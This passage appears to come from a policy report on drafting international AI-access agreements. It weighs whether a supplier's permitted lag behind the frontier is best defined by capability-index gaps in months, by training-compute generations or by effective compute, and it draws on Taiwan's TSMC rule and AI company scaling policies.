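| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general index | Trend lines | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, general index | Average since January 2026, 5% rule | 4 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | First closed model at or above | 3.4 |
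| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general index | Most similar older model | about 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight, cybersecurity | Most similar older model | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | Neighbouring models; trend lines | 4.4–5.3; 6.1 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight, furniture assembly | Single benchmark | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity index | Date the frontier had the same score | 6–7 |

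The estimates in this table are not comparable enough to show a trend. Even Epoch AI's two general estimates, three months and then four, cover periods of very different length and use different editions of its index. In 2025, Epoch compared the open-weight gap of about seven points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the September 2026 data, o3 is only three points behind GPT-5.

The most recent figures are harder to use. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but this is a prediction, not a measurement. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 percent. Readers can't convert a percentage into months unless they know the scale and how fast the frontier rises on it. On Epoch AI's index, a percentage is meaningless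 because its zero point is arbitrary.

An agreement should let its laboratory decline to state a lag in months when it has too few results. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The two institutes placed Kimi K3 on a cybersecurity scale with a wide error bar, because its position rested on one benchmark with 41 tasks, and they stated no lag.

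### Error bars in months

In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K2.6 has a 90% interval of 149.4 to 152.6 points. On the trend line, those two scores correspond to lags of 9.0 and 6.3 months, around the point estimate of 7.6. The interval in the May data was wider, from 148.4 to 159.3 points, which spans more than nine months at 14 points a year.

Much of the error behind the wide May intervals was probably common to all the strong models, and an error that moves two models equally does not change the gap between them. The upper end was 7.6 points above the central score for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, 7.7 for Kimi K2.6 and 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. These similar figures suggest that the recalculations stretched the top of the scale and raised all four models together. In the September data, the two anchor models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have no interval, and the intervals for the other models are narrower.

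For two models with margins of error a and b, the margin for the gap is √(a² + b² − 2rab), where r is the correlation between their errors. In September the margins are about 3.0 points for GPT-5.5 Pro and 1.6 for Kimi K2.6. If the errors are independent (r = 0), the margin for the gap is 3.4 points, or 2.9 months at 14 points a year. If they are perfectly correlated (r = 1), it is 1.4 points, or 1.2 months. Nobody can calculate r from the published intervals, but the laboratory doesn't need it, because it can compute the lag in each recalculation of the index and report the range of results. The clause should require that range instead of separate intervals for the two scores.

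CAISI's margins of error are small by comparison. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found about level with GPT-5, released eight and a half months before GPT-5.5. A month is therefore roughly 54 points, and CAISI's margin of 28 points for each model is about half a month. But the other indices put DeepSeek V4 Pro between two and eight and a half months behind, so a narrow interval says little about how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests.

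Intervals can be much wider in a single field. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a cybersecurity index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The index combined about fifteen benchmarks, and the trend was a straight line from early 2025. A jump like that would make a cybersecurity limit set in months very hard to enforce.

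New data can also move a lag by more than the laboratory's margin. Between May and September, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Kimi K2.6's fell from 151.6 to 151.0, although neither model had changed. At 14 points a year, the gap between them grew from 6.6 to 9.2 months. The lag counted from the first frontier model above Kimi K2.6 stayed at 5.0 months, because that model was still Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K3's score was also revised, from the preliminary 155.5 that scaling01 used in July to 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data. That revision shortens its lag on Epoch AI's trend line from 6.7 to 5.1 months, but the two neighbouring frontier models stay the same.

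This stability is a good reason to count from actual releases, but the measured lag can jump when the supplied model scores close to a record-setting model. The models that set new records between August 2025 and June 2026 came out 23 to 61 days apart, so a small revision that lifts the supplied model past one of them can cut the lag by up to two months.

### The shortest lag that can be enforced

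If the parties have fixed the index, its version and the conversion rule, a cautious margin for a general index, based on the evidence above, is about three months either way. This estimate comes from a handful of models, and a laboratory that tests both models itself under identical conditions might achieve a smaller margin.

| Maximum lag in the clause | Supplier can prove compliance if the measured lag is at most | Recipient can prove a breach if the measured lag is more than |
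|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |

With a three-month limit, the supplier could prove compliance only by handing over a model that matched the frontier, and the recipient could prove a breach only if the lag reached six months. Six months is probably the shortest limit worth setting when the lag is converted from an index gap, and a supplier that bears the burden of proof would still have to aim for three. A twelve-month limit leaves more room for error. Parties that want a limit shorter than six months should count from a release date, which they can establish to the day, and use the index to check the model's quality.

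Compliance is harder to prove when the agreement also sets a minimum lag. If the lag must be between three and nine months and the margin of error is three months either way, only a measured lag of exactly six months would prove that the supplier had respected both bounds. If the laboratory can reduce the margin to 1.5 months, any measured lag from 4.5 to 7.5 months would prove it. The gap between the bounds should therefore be well over twice the margin, and the parties should use a trial round to estimate the margin before they agree on the bounds.

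Repeating the measurement each quarter won't necessarily narrow the margin of error. If the laboratory uses the same tests on the same two models, most of the error will be the same each time, and four results that agree may be little better than one. A second measurement is much more useful if the laboratory draws new tasks.

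## Setting the lag in generations of training compute

Converting an index gap into months requires a laboratory to test both models and leaves a margin of error of about three months. The parties can avoid most of the testing by measuring the models' training compute instead. A clause might read: "The recipient may use any model that the supplier's companies have released and that they trained with at most one tenth of the reference frontier's training compute." This sets both bounds, because the supplier may withhold every model above the limit and the recipient can pick the best one within it.

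### The size of a generation

If the frontier model took F FLOP to train and each generation is a k-fold increase in training compute, a model n generations back took at most F ÷ kⁿ. With F = 5 × 10²⁶ and tenfold generations, the limit is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one generation back and 5 × 10²⁴ for two. With fourfold generations, the limit for two generations back is F ÷ 16, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The clause therefore has to state the factor as well as the number of generations.

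It should also define a generation as a ratio, not a fixed band. If one generation ran from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and the next from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be a generation apart, although the second took only 1.2 times as much compute.

A generation has no fixed length in months. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) put the doubling time for the compute used in the largest training runs at about seven months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 23 months (7 × log₂ 10), so a supplier whose companies trained only ever-larger models would owe the recipient each model about two years after its release. But companies also release smaller models. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini on the same day as GPT-5, and in Epoch AI's data from May 2026 it scores 4.4 points lower, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI hasn't published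 the training compute of either model. If GPT-5 mini used less than a tenth as much as GPT-5, the sample clause would have entitled the recipient to it on release day.

### Counting the operations

An auditor can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines. The calculation from the model uses the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is roughly

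C ≈ 6ND

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should be the number of active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. It was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 22 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. If the clause didn't specify active parameters, someone could use all 235 billion and get 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would move the model up a full tenfold generation.

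The calculation from the machines multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed that the training run achieved. Suppose 20,000 chips run for 90 days, each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that:

20,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Purchase records and logs establish the number of chips and the days fairly well. The share of top speed the chips achieved is easier to dispute, and a range of 30% to 50% gives 4.7 to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Top speed depends on the number format, since many chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Some training software repeats calculations to save memory, which can add up to a third to the hardware-based count but doesn't change 6ND. The annex should specify one method for the official figure and use the other as a check.

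The parties also have to agree on which computation counts as training compute. Older estimates often covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and train on synthetic data, which other models generate. For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on one takes about 6N. In the following hypothetical example, a model with 30 billion active parameters trains partly on text generated by a teacher model with 300 billion.

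| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher writes 5 trillion of those tokens | 2 × 3 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² | 0.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Model learns from its attempts | 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |

Pretraining is less than half of the total. The table also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and whether to count it is as much a political choice as a technical one. If the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the rules add this to the student's total, the student counts as a frontier-sized model and the recipient won't get it for years. If the rules ignore it, the recipient may be entitled at once to a model with much of the teacher's ability.

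The supplier will usually want to include the teacher's training, and the recipient will usually want to leave it out. A workable compromise is to count the operations used to generate the teacher's text but not those used to train the teacher, and to protect the supplier's lead with a short minimum delay after release.

When a company merges several trained models into one, every training run behind those models should count once. The count can exclude failed experiments and safety tests, because they leave nothing in the model. The parties have to apply the same rules to the frontier model and the supplied model. The clause depends only on the ratio between the two models' counts, so an error that doubles both doesn't affect the result.

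### Records and legal thresholds

Training compute appeals to drafters because the figure is fixed before anyone tests the model. Unlike with a benchmark score, nobody can lower it by choosing a weak prompt or raise it by training on leaked questions, and it has no maximum. A large run also leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity bills and job-scheduling logs. An auditor can compare these records, which makes it difficult, though not impossible, to misreport the figure by a large amount. Scharre considers training compute a promising basis for regulation because nobody can train a frontier model without massive amounts of it.

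Lawmakers already use training compute to set legal thresholds. As enacted, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can change that figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's definition includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so large developers there already need to count more than pretraining compute.

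These thresholds are fixed, which makes them poor templates for a lag. They also cover some weak models and leave out stronger ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 is above the EU threshold, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026 that scores 22 points higher, is below it.

### Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5

The same problem affects a ratio. The table gives estimates and scores from Epoch AI's May data, with Epoch AI's confidence label for each entry.

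| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 141.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 144.6 |
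| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Grok 4, from the American company xAI, was trained with about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If each generation is a tenfold increase in compute, Kimi K2.5 is 1.9 generations behind (log₁₀ 86), yet it scores 0.8 points higher. That difference is far smaller than the margin of error, so it's safer to call the two models equal. The compute estimates are also uncertain, but even if the figure for Grok 4 were three times too high and the one for Kimi K2.5 three times too low, the ratio would still be almost ten, or about one generation.

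The six months between the two releases explain only part of this. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, used about an eighth of the compute, and scores 2.6 points higher. Models trained with similar compute can also differ in ability. Kimi K2.5 took only a little more compute than gpt-oss-120b but scores 7.4 points higher, about six months of progress at the frontier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute doesn't stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models under the cap. Effective compute, the next unit, is meant to correct for better algorithms.

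If the reference frontier were the model that took the most compute, Grok 4, the line would be at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an American company had trained Kimi K2.5, the supplier would then have had to hand it over on release day, although it was no weaker than Grok 4. If the reference frontier were instead the model with the highest score, GPT-5, the line would be at 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The recipient could not then get Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gpt-oss-120b would be the only American model in the table that fell below the line.

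Epoch AI's data include no training compute estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models then on the market. The agreement must therefore require the supplier's companies to tell an auditor how much compute they used to train their models.

### Ways to shift the line

A supplier that wants to hold the recipient back benefits from a low compute count for the frontier model, because the line is a tenth of that count. If a company pretrains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and spends another 4 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, but only pretraining counts, the line is 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁵. The same happens if the company merges five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each and the clause counts only the largest. The agreement can address both problems by counting every operation that changed the weights or produced training data, no matter where it ran or who ran it,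 and by having the register of models list the earlier models from which each one descends.

Companies can also move work into inference, the computing a model does when it answers, and a count of training compute leaves this out. Adding inference to the count wouldn't help, because total inference compute depends on how many people use the model. The parity rule and token quota suggested for the calendar clause protect the recipient better.

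A very large but inefficient run raises the line. A company that wanted to export its better small models could train a poor model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and raise the line from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. This would be expensive, because the run would occupy the 20,000 chips in the earlier example for about eight years. It is more likely that a company would try to train a good model and fail, which would have the same effect. The clause can prevent such runs from raising the line by counting a run towards the reference frontier only if the resulting model scores at least as high as the current frontier model on an agreed index. This requires a test, but the test only has to show which of two models is better.

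Under this condition, a small, efficient new model can lower the line even as the frontier advances. If the new best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and its predecessor took 5 × 10²⁶, the line drops to a fifth of its old level. The agreement can prevent this by providing that the line never falls. But if the new best model took only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is already below the line, the supplier would then have to provide access to it immediately. A minimum delay after release, say three months, would prevent that.

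The supplier can also disqualify a good small model by giving it pointless extra training until it passes the compute threshold. A model just below the threshold needs little extra training to pass it. The auditor should therefore ignore any training after the last checkpoint at which the model's scores were still rising.

### Taiwan's rule for overseas chip plants

Taiwan has applied a lag in generations to chipmaking. The government requires Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, to keep its plants abroad a set number of process generations behind, so that its newest manufacturing processes stay in Taiwan. Officials call the rule N-1 or N-2, where N is the newest generation in Taiwan. The industry labels generations in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced process.

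Taiwan has changed the required lag repeatedly. Chipmakers originally had to keep production abroad at least two generations behind production at home, but in January 2025 the economics ministry announced that it would no longer bar TSMC from investing in 2 nm production in the United States (Taipei Times, 2025). In March a minister told legislators that a one-generation lag, or N-1, applied to TSMC's American investment (TVBS News, *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment*, 2025). The premier also named N-1 as the aim when the legislature tightened the investment law that spring (heise online, *Now official*). The government later considered returning to two generations (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*), and a deputy science minister told legislators that N-2 was the principle in use (TVBS News).

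The number could change so easily because it isn't in the statute. *產業創新條例增訂第六十七條之三條文* (2025), published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, requires prior approval for investments abroad in certain places, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry may refuse an investment, or attach conditions, if it would affect national security or harm economic development. The text doesn't mention generations. This suits a government that wants discretion over its own companies, but a recipient state would have no such discretion, so an access agreement has to put the number and the definition in the treaty itself.

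The law also doesn't settle what counts as a generation. The deputy minister explained that TSMC could take its 1.6 nm process abroad only once it had developed a 1.2 nm or 1.4 nm process in Taiwan. If 1.4 nm comes directly after 1.6 nm, that is a lag of one generation, not two. Tom's Hardware puts the resulting lag at two or even four years, depending on how one counts. TSMC names its own processes, and an interagency committee under the economics ministry decides on each investment. *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan* (Yih, 2026) describes the committee as working case by case. The main opposition party wants some investments to need the legislature's approval as well, but Yih objects that a technological advantage can shift within months, faster than legislators are likely to decide. Defining a generation as a stated factor of training compute leaves a company less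 room to influence the count, because renaming a model doesn't change its FLOP count.

Enforcement relies on advance approval. In July 2026 the ministry cleared a US$20 billion payment by TSMC to its Arizona subsidiary, its sixth approval for the company's American operations, bringing the total to US$44 billion (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026)). A company that invests without approval faces a fine of at most NT$1 million, and up to NT$10 million (about US$300,000) each time it ignores an order to correct, stop or withdraw the investment. These fines are small next to the investments, so the power to order a withdrawal is probably the greater deterrent. A supplier state could require similar advance approval for its companies' exports, but a recipient needs a remedy against the supplier state, and Taiwan's law gives foreign customers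 none.

Overseas plants also raise the question of when to measure the lag. Tseng and Shih report that in June 2024 the ministry approved a TSMC plant in Kumamoto, Japan, for chips of 6 to 12 nm. TSMC later decided to make 3 nm chips there, and t.media reported that the ministry was still waiting for a revised application. In July 2026 TSMC announced four more chip plants in Arizona for 2 nm and more advanced processes (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026)). Whether they comply could depend on whether officials compare them with Taiwan's newest process at approval or when production starts. The Cabinet responded that the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan, but it didn't mention a number of generations (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)). An access agreement should require the comparison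 on the day the recipient's service starts, and again whenever a new frontier model enters the register.

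## Setting the lag in effective compute

Kimi K2.5 scored about as high as Grok 4 with roughly an 86th of the training compute, and a clause that counts only FLOP can't account for that. Effective compute is meant to correct for this by giving a model credit for better methods. A clause might read: "The recipient may use any released model whose effective compute is at most one tenth of the reference frontier's." Deciding how much credit to give is difficult.

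### The formula and a worked example

Effective compute is

E = C × A

where C is the training compute and A is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result since an agreed reference date. "Methods" includes the design of the network, the training procedure and the data. If the compute needed halves every H months, then t months after the reference date A = 2^(t/H).

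*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of H. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Suppose the reference frontier is a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and two years have passed since the reference date. At eight months per halving, A = 2³ = 8.

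| Compute needed halves every | A after two years | Effective compute of the frontier model | Limit for the recipient (one tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 28 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 months | 8 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 14 months | 3.3 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

Suppose the supplier's companies also have a model from the reference date that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its A is 1, so its effective compute is 10²⁶. The recipient is entitled to it if the compute needed halves every 5 months, but not if it halves every 8 or 14 months.

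A "tenfold lag" is just as uncertain when converted to months. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so if training compute stayed constant, the frontier would need 17, 27 or 47 months to move ten times ahead of an old model. Growth in that compute narrows the range, because more of the increase then comes from training compute, which an auditor can count. If training compute doubles every seven months, as Scharre estimated in 2024, the figures fall to about 10, 12 and 15.5 months.

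### Three ways to estimate A

Ho and Besiroglu's team used a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and its data:

error = e + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The researchers collected results for 231 models on standard text collections. They let each parameter and each token count for more every year, and estimated the rates of improvement that best fitted the results. Since training compute is about 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every eight months.

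The method assumes that all companies have equally good techniques on any given date, which is plainly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges this and cites a critic, Parker Whitfill, who argues that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. It also reports a much wider interval from updated data, in which efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year. At those rates, A could be anything from about 2 to 4,100 after two years. The interval of 5 to 14 months is therefore best treated as a historical estimate.

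A laboratory can instead train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) did this with a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained every combination at one budget and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

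Multiplying the two factors gives a gain of 44 times, but the new recipe and new data together gained only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortfall in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The separate gains from the improvements they tested multiply to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. An auditor therefore can't work out a company's total gain by testing its innovations one by one and multiplying the results.

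The third method starts from a capability index. Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on joining benchmarks, assume that a model's score S rises steadily with the logarithm of its training compute:

S = k × ln C + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

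The result depends heavily on which model family the slope comes from. Llama 2 gives a factor of four, the original Llama five and Llama 3.1 twenty, and the intervals together run from 1 to 50. The paper reports the least confidence in the Llama 3.1 figure but no strong reason to exclude it. It also gets a factor of nine by following the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores.

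Public data on training compute are too sparse to settle the matter, and comparing two models can give an absurd result. By an estimate Epoch AI uses, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that pace lasted a year, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

The agreement among several estimates supports an eight-month figure less strongly than it appears to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from three sources. The second is a guess by Amodei. The third comes from falling prices for open models, so it reflects the cost of running models more than the cost of training them.

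### Gains that grow with scale

The formula uses one value of A for all models from a given date. But some methods help large models much more than small ones, so A depends on C.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to an early form of Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same small gain at every size.

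This may explain why the older estimate was hard to account for. A halving every eight months compounds to a gain of a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale. At the scale of 2023, they could account for a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year. On this view, much of the measured progress came from companies applying a few good ideas to ever larger models.

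The evidence is suggestive but limited. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating far beyond the scale of those runs. A better-tuned LSTM might also have performed better. Patel and Han suggest that the effect of scale may be the opposite for data, since careful filtering may matter less to large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text as well.

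For an access agreement, this means a laboratory can't measure A with small runs and apply it to a frontier model. If the gains do grow with scale, the measured value of A will be too low. That lowers the estimate of the frontier's effective compute, and therefore the limit on what the recipient may use.

### Post-training and inference

Most of these estimates describe pretraining, although companies now get much of their improvement from later stages. Few public figures exist for the compute used in post-training, so researchers can't fit a trend to it in the same way. Epoch AI's survey lists gains from individual post-training techniques equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. On science and mathematics tests, it lists a gain of roughly 10 times for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

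The gain from reasoning depends on how much inference compute the model may use. C does not include inference compute, so the clause needs the same fixed token budget as an index clause.

Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training together is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The post says the guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Method | Yearly factor | Range | A after two years |
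|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling-law fit, pretraining only | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, on the same method | Updated data | 3 | 1.5–64 | 9 |
| Patel and Han | Retraining at small scale | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 | – | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6 | 1–50 | 36 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, with post-training | 10 | 2–50 | 100 |

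The ranges are of different kinds, and Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the error within their small experiment. The central estimates alone give values of A after two years from 2.5 to 100, so the parties' choice of which rate to write into the treaty would determine the outcome.

Distilled models are another problem for the definition. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger teacher model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. Its A is over 30 if we count only the student's own training. But distillation requires a trained teacher, so it can't advance the frontier as an ordinary thirtyfold gain would.

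### Re-testing intervals in company policies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to re-test their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published that December, called for tests at every doubling.

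Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that would have been needed to train a model without any improvements in technique. In practice, the company planned to track the model's capabilities, for example its error on a test set. It also wanted a safety buffer, so that a test would give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

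In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer from its policy but kept the fourfold trigger. It reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish a sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

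Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines effective compute more exactly. Effective compute increases by a factor of K when performance on relevant tasks improves as much as it would from training the baseline model with K times the compute. Anthropic calls the measurement an open research question and warns that it may replace the metric. It counted improvements in fine-tuning and prompting separately, by calendar time, because it had no metric for them.

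In the same policy, Anthropic made a rough estimate that effective compute grew by an average of 35 times a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied yearly growth factors of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training. The 2.8 is the eight-month halving time expressed as a yearly rate, and Anthropic labelled the 3 an informal estimate. One of the policy's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research was two years of such growth within one year, or roughly 1,000 times (35²).

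The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, no longer uses effective compute. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds a discussion when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. The policy replaced the thousandfold threshold with a new one: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified that it meant progress in aggregate capabilities.

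Anthropic said that it couldn't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that it now preferred to require strong arguments for safety. A company can run its own policy on that basis, but a recipient state can't, because "significantly more capable" leaves the decision to the supplier. Drafters can learn from this that a company with full access to its own models and records kept redefining the measure for two and a half years and then stopped relying on it.

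### The circularity objection

Nobody can read A off a training log. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* quotes the complaint that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever remains after compute. Finding that remainder requires measuring the model's capability, so it seems simpler to define the lag directly in terms of capability.

The algebra supports the objection. Take the equation S = k × ln C + b, and call the quality of methods at the reference date b₀. Then A = e^((b − b₀) ÷ k), and

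E = C × A = e^((S − b₀) ÷ k)

A model's effective compute depends only on its index score and two constants, not on its training compute. The ratio of two models' effective compute depends only on k and the gap between their scores. A tenfold lag is a score gap of k × ln 10, which is 0.39 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper.

GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale. If it is the frontier, the limit is 2.26, about the score of Claude Opus 4. The limit is 2.37 if k comes from Llama 3.1 and 2.19 if it comes from Llama 2. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in the same data, so a tenfold lag equals 6 to 10 months of progress, depending on which old Llama family the parties use to set k. They could avoid a dispute over that choice by writing "0.39 units" in the clause.

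Since C drops out, it no longer matters for the two models whether the count includes a teacher's training or the synthetic data, which is a small benefit. Including either raises C but lowers A to match.

The parties could avoid this circularity by fixing A in advance, for example as 2^(t/8), and multiplying it by the audited FLOP. But a fixed schedule gives all models released on the same date the same credit, so it doesn't solve the problem that effective compute was supposed to solve. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4, which multiplies its credit by a further 1.7. Grok 4 would still have about 51 times Kimi K2.5's effective compute (86 ÷ 1.7), although the two models score about the same.

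Defenders of effective compute can reply that it allows prediction. An index needs a model to test, but a company knows its planned C before a run begins and can estimate A from smaller runs. It can also track the model's error during pretraining. Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on such monitoring. If a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, the company would pause until that security was in place.

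A forecast could give both states in an access agreement time to prepare. Suppose the frontier model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a company plans a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with methods that look three times as efficient. The new model should have 12 times the effective compute of the current frontier model, which would then be more than tenfold behind and due to the recipient. Months before the new model is finished, the supplier could start work on export safeguards and the recipient could reserve computing capacity.

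The forecast may be wrong. If the new methods are only twice as efficient at full scale, the increase is eightfold and the company owes nothing. Epoch AI cites an engineer who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A forecast made during pretraining also leaves out whatever the company adds afterwards. So the reply justifies requiring the company to give notice of large runs and estimate their effect, but what the recipient gets should depend on a test of the finished model.

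### Secrets, baselines and tasks

As with raw training compute, a low figure for the frontier model lowers the recipient's limit. If the auditor calculates A from publicly known methods, a company can keep the figure low by not disclosing its own. If a secret technique doubled efficiency, the frontier model's official effective compute, and therefore the recipient's limit, would be half what it should be.

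The auditor could demand the full recipe and retrain with it, but training techniques are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to restrict them to employees who need to know. The supplier will be especially reluctant to disclose them in a process involving a state that might later leave the agreement and build its own models. Measuring the finished model's performance instead would keep the recipe secret, but the agreement would then be using an index clause again.

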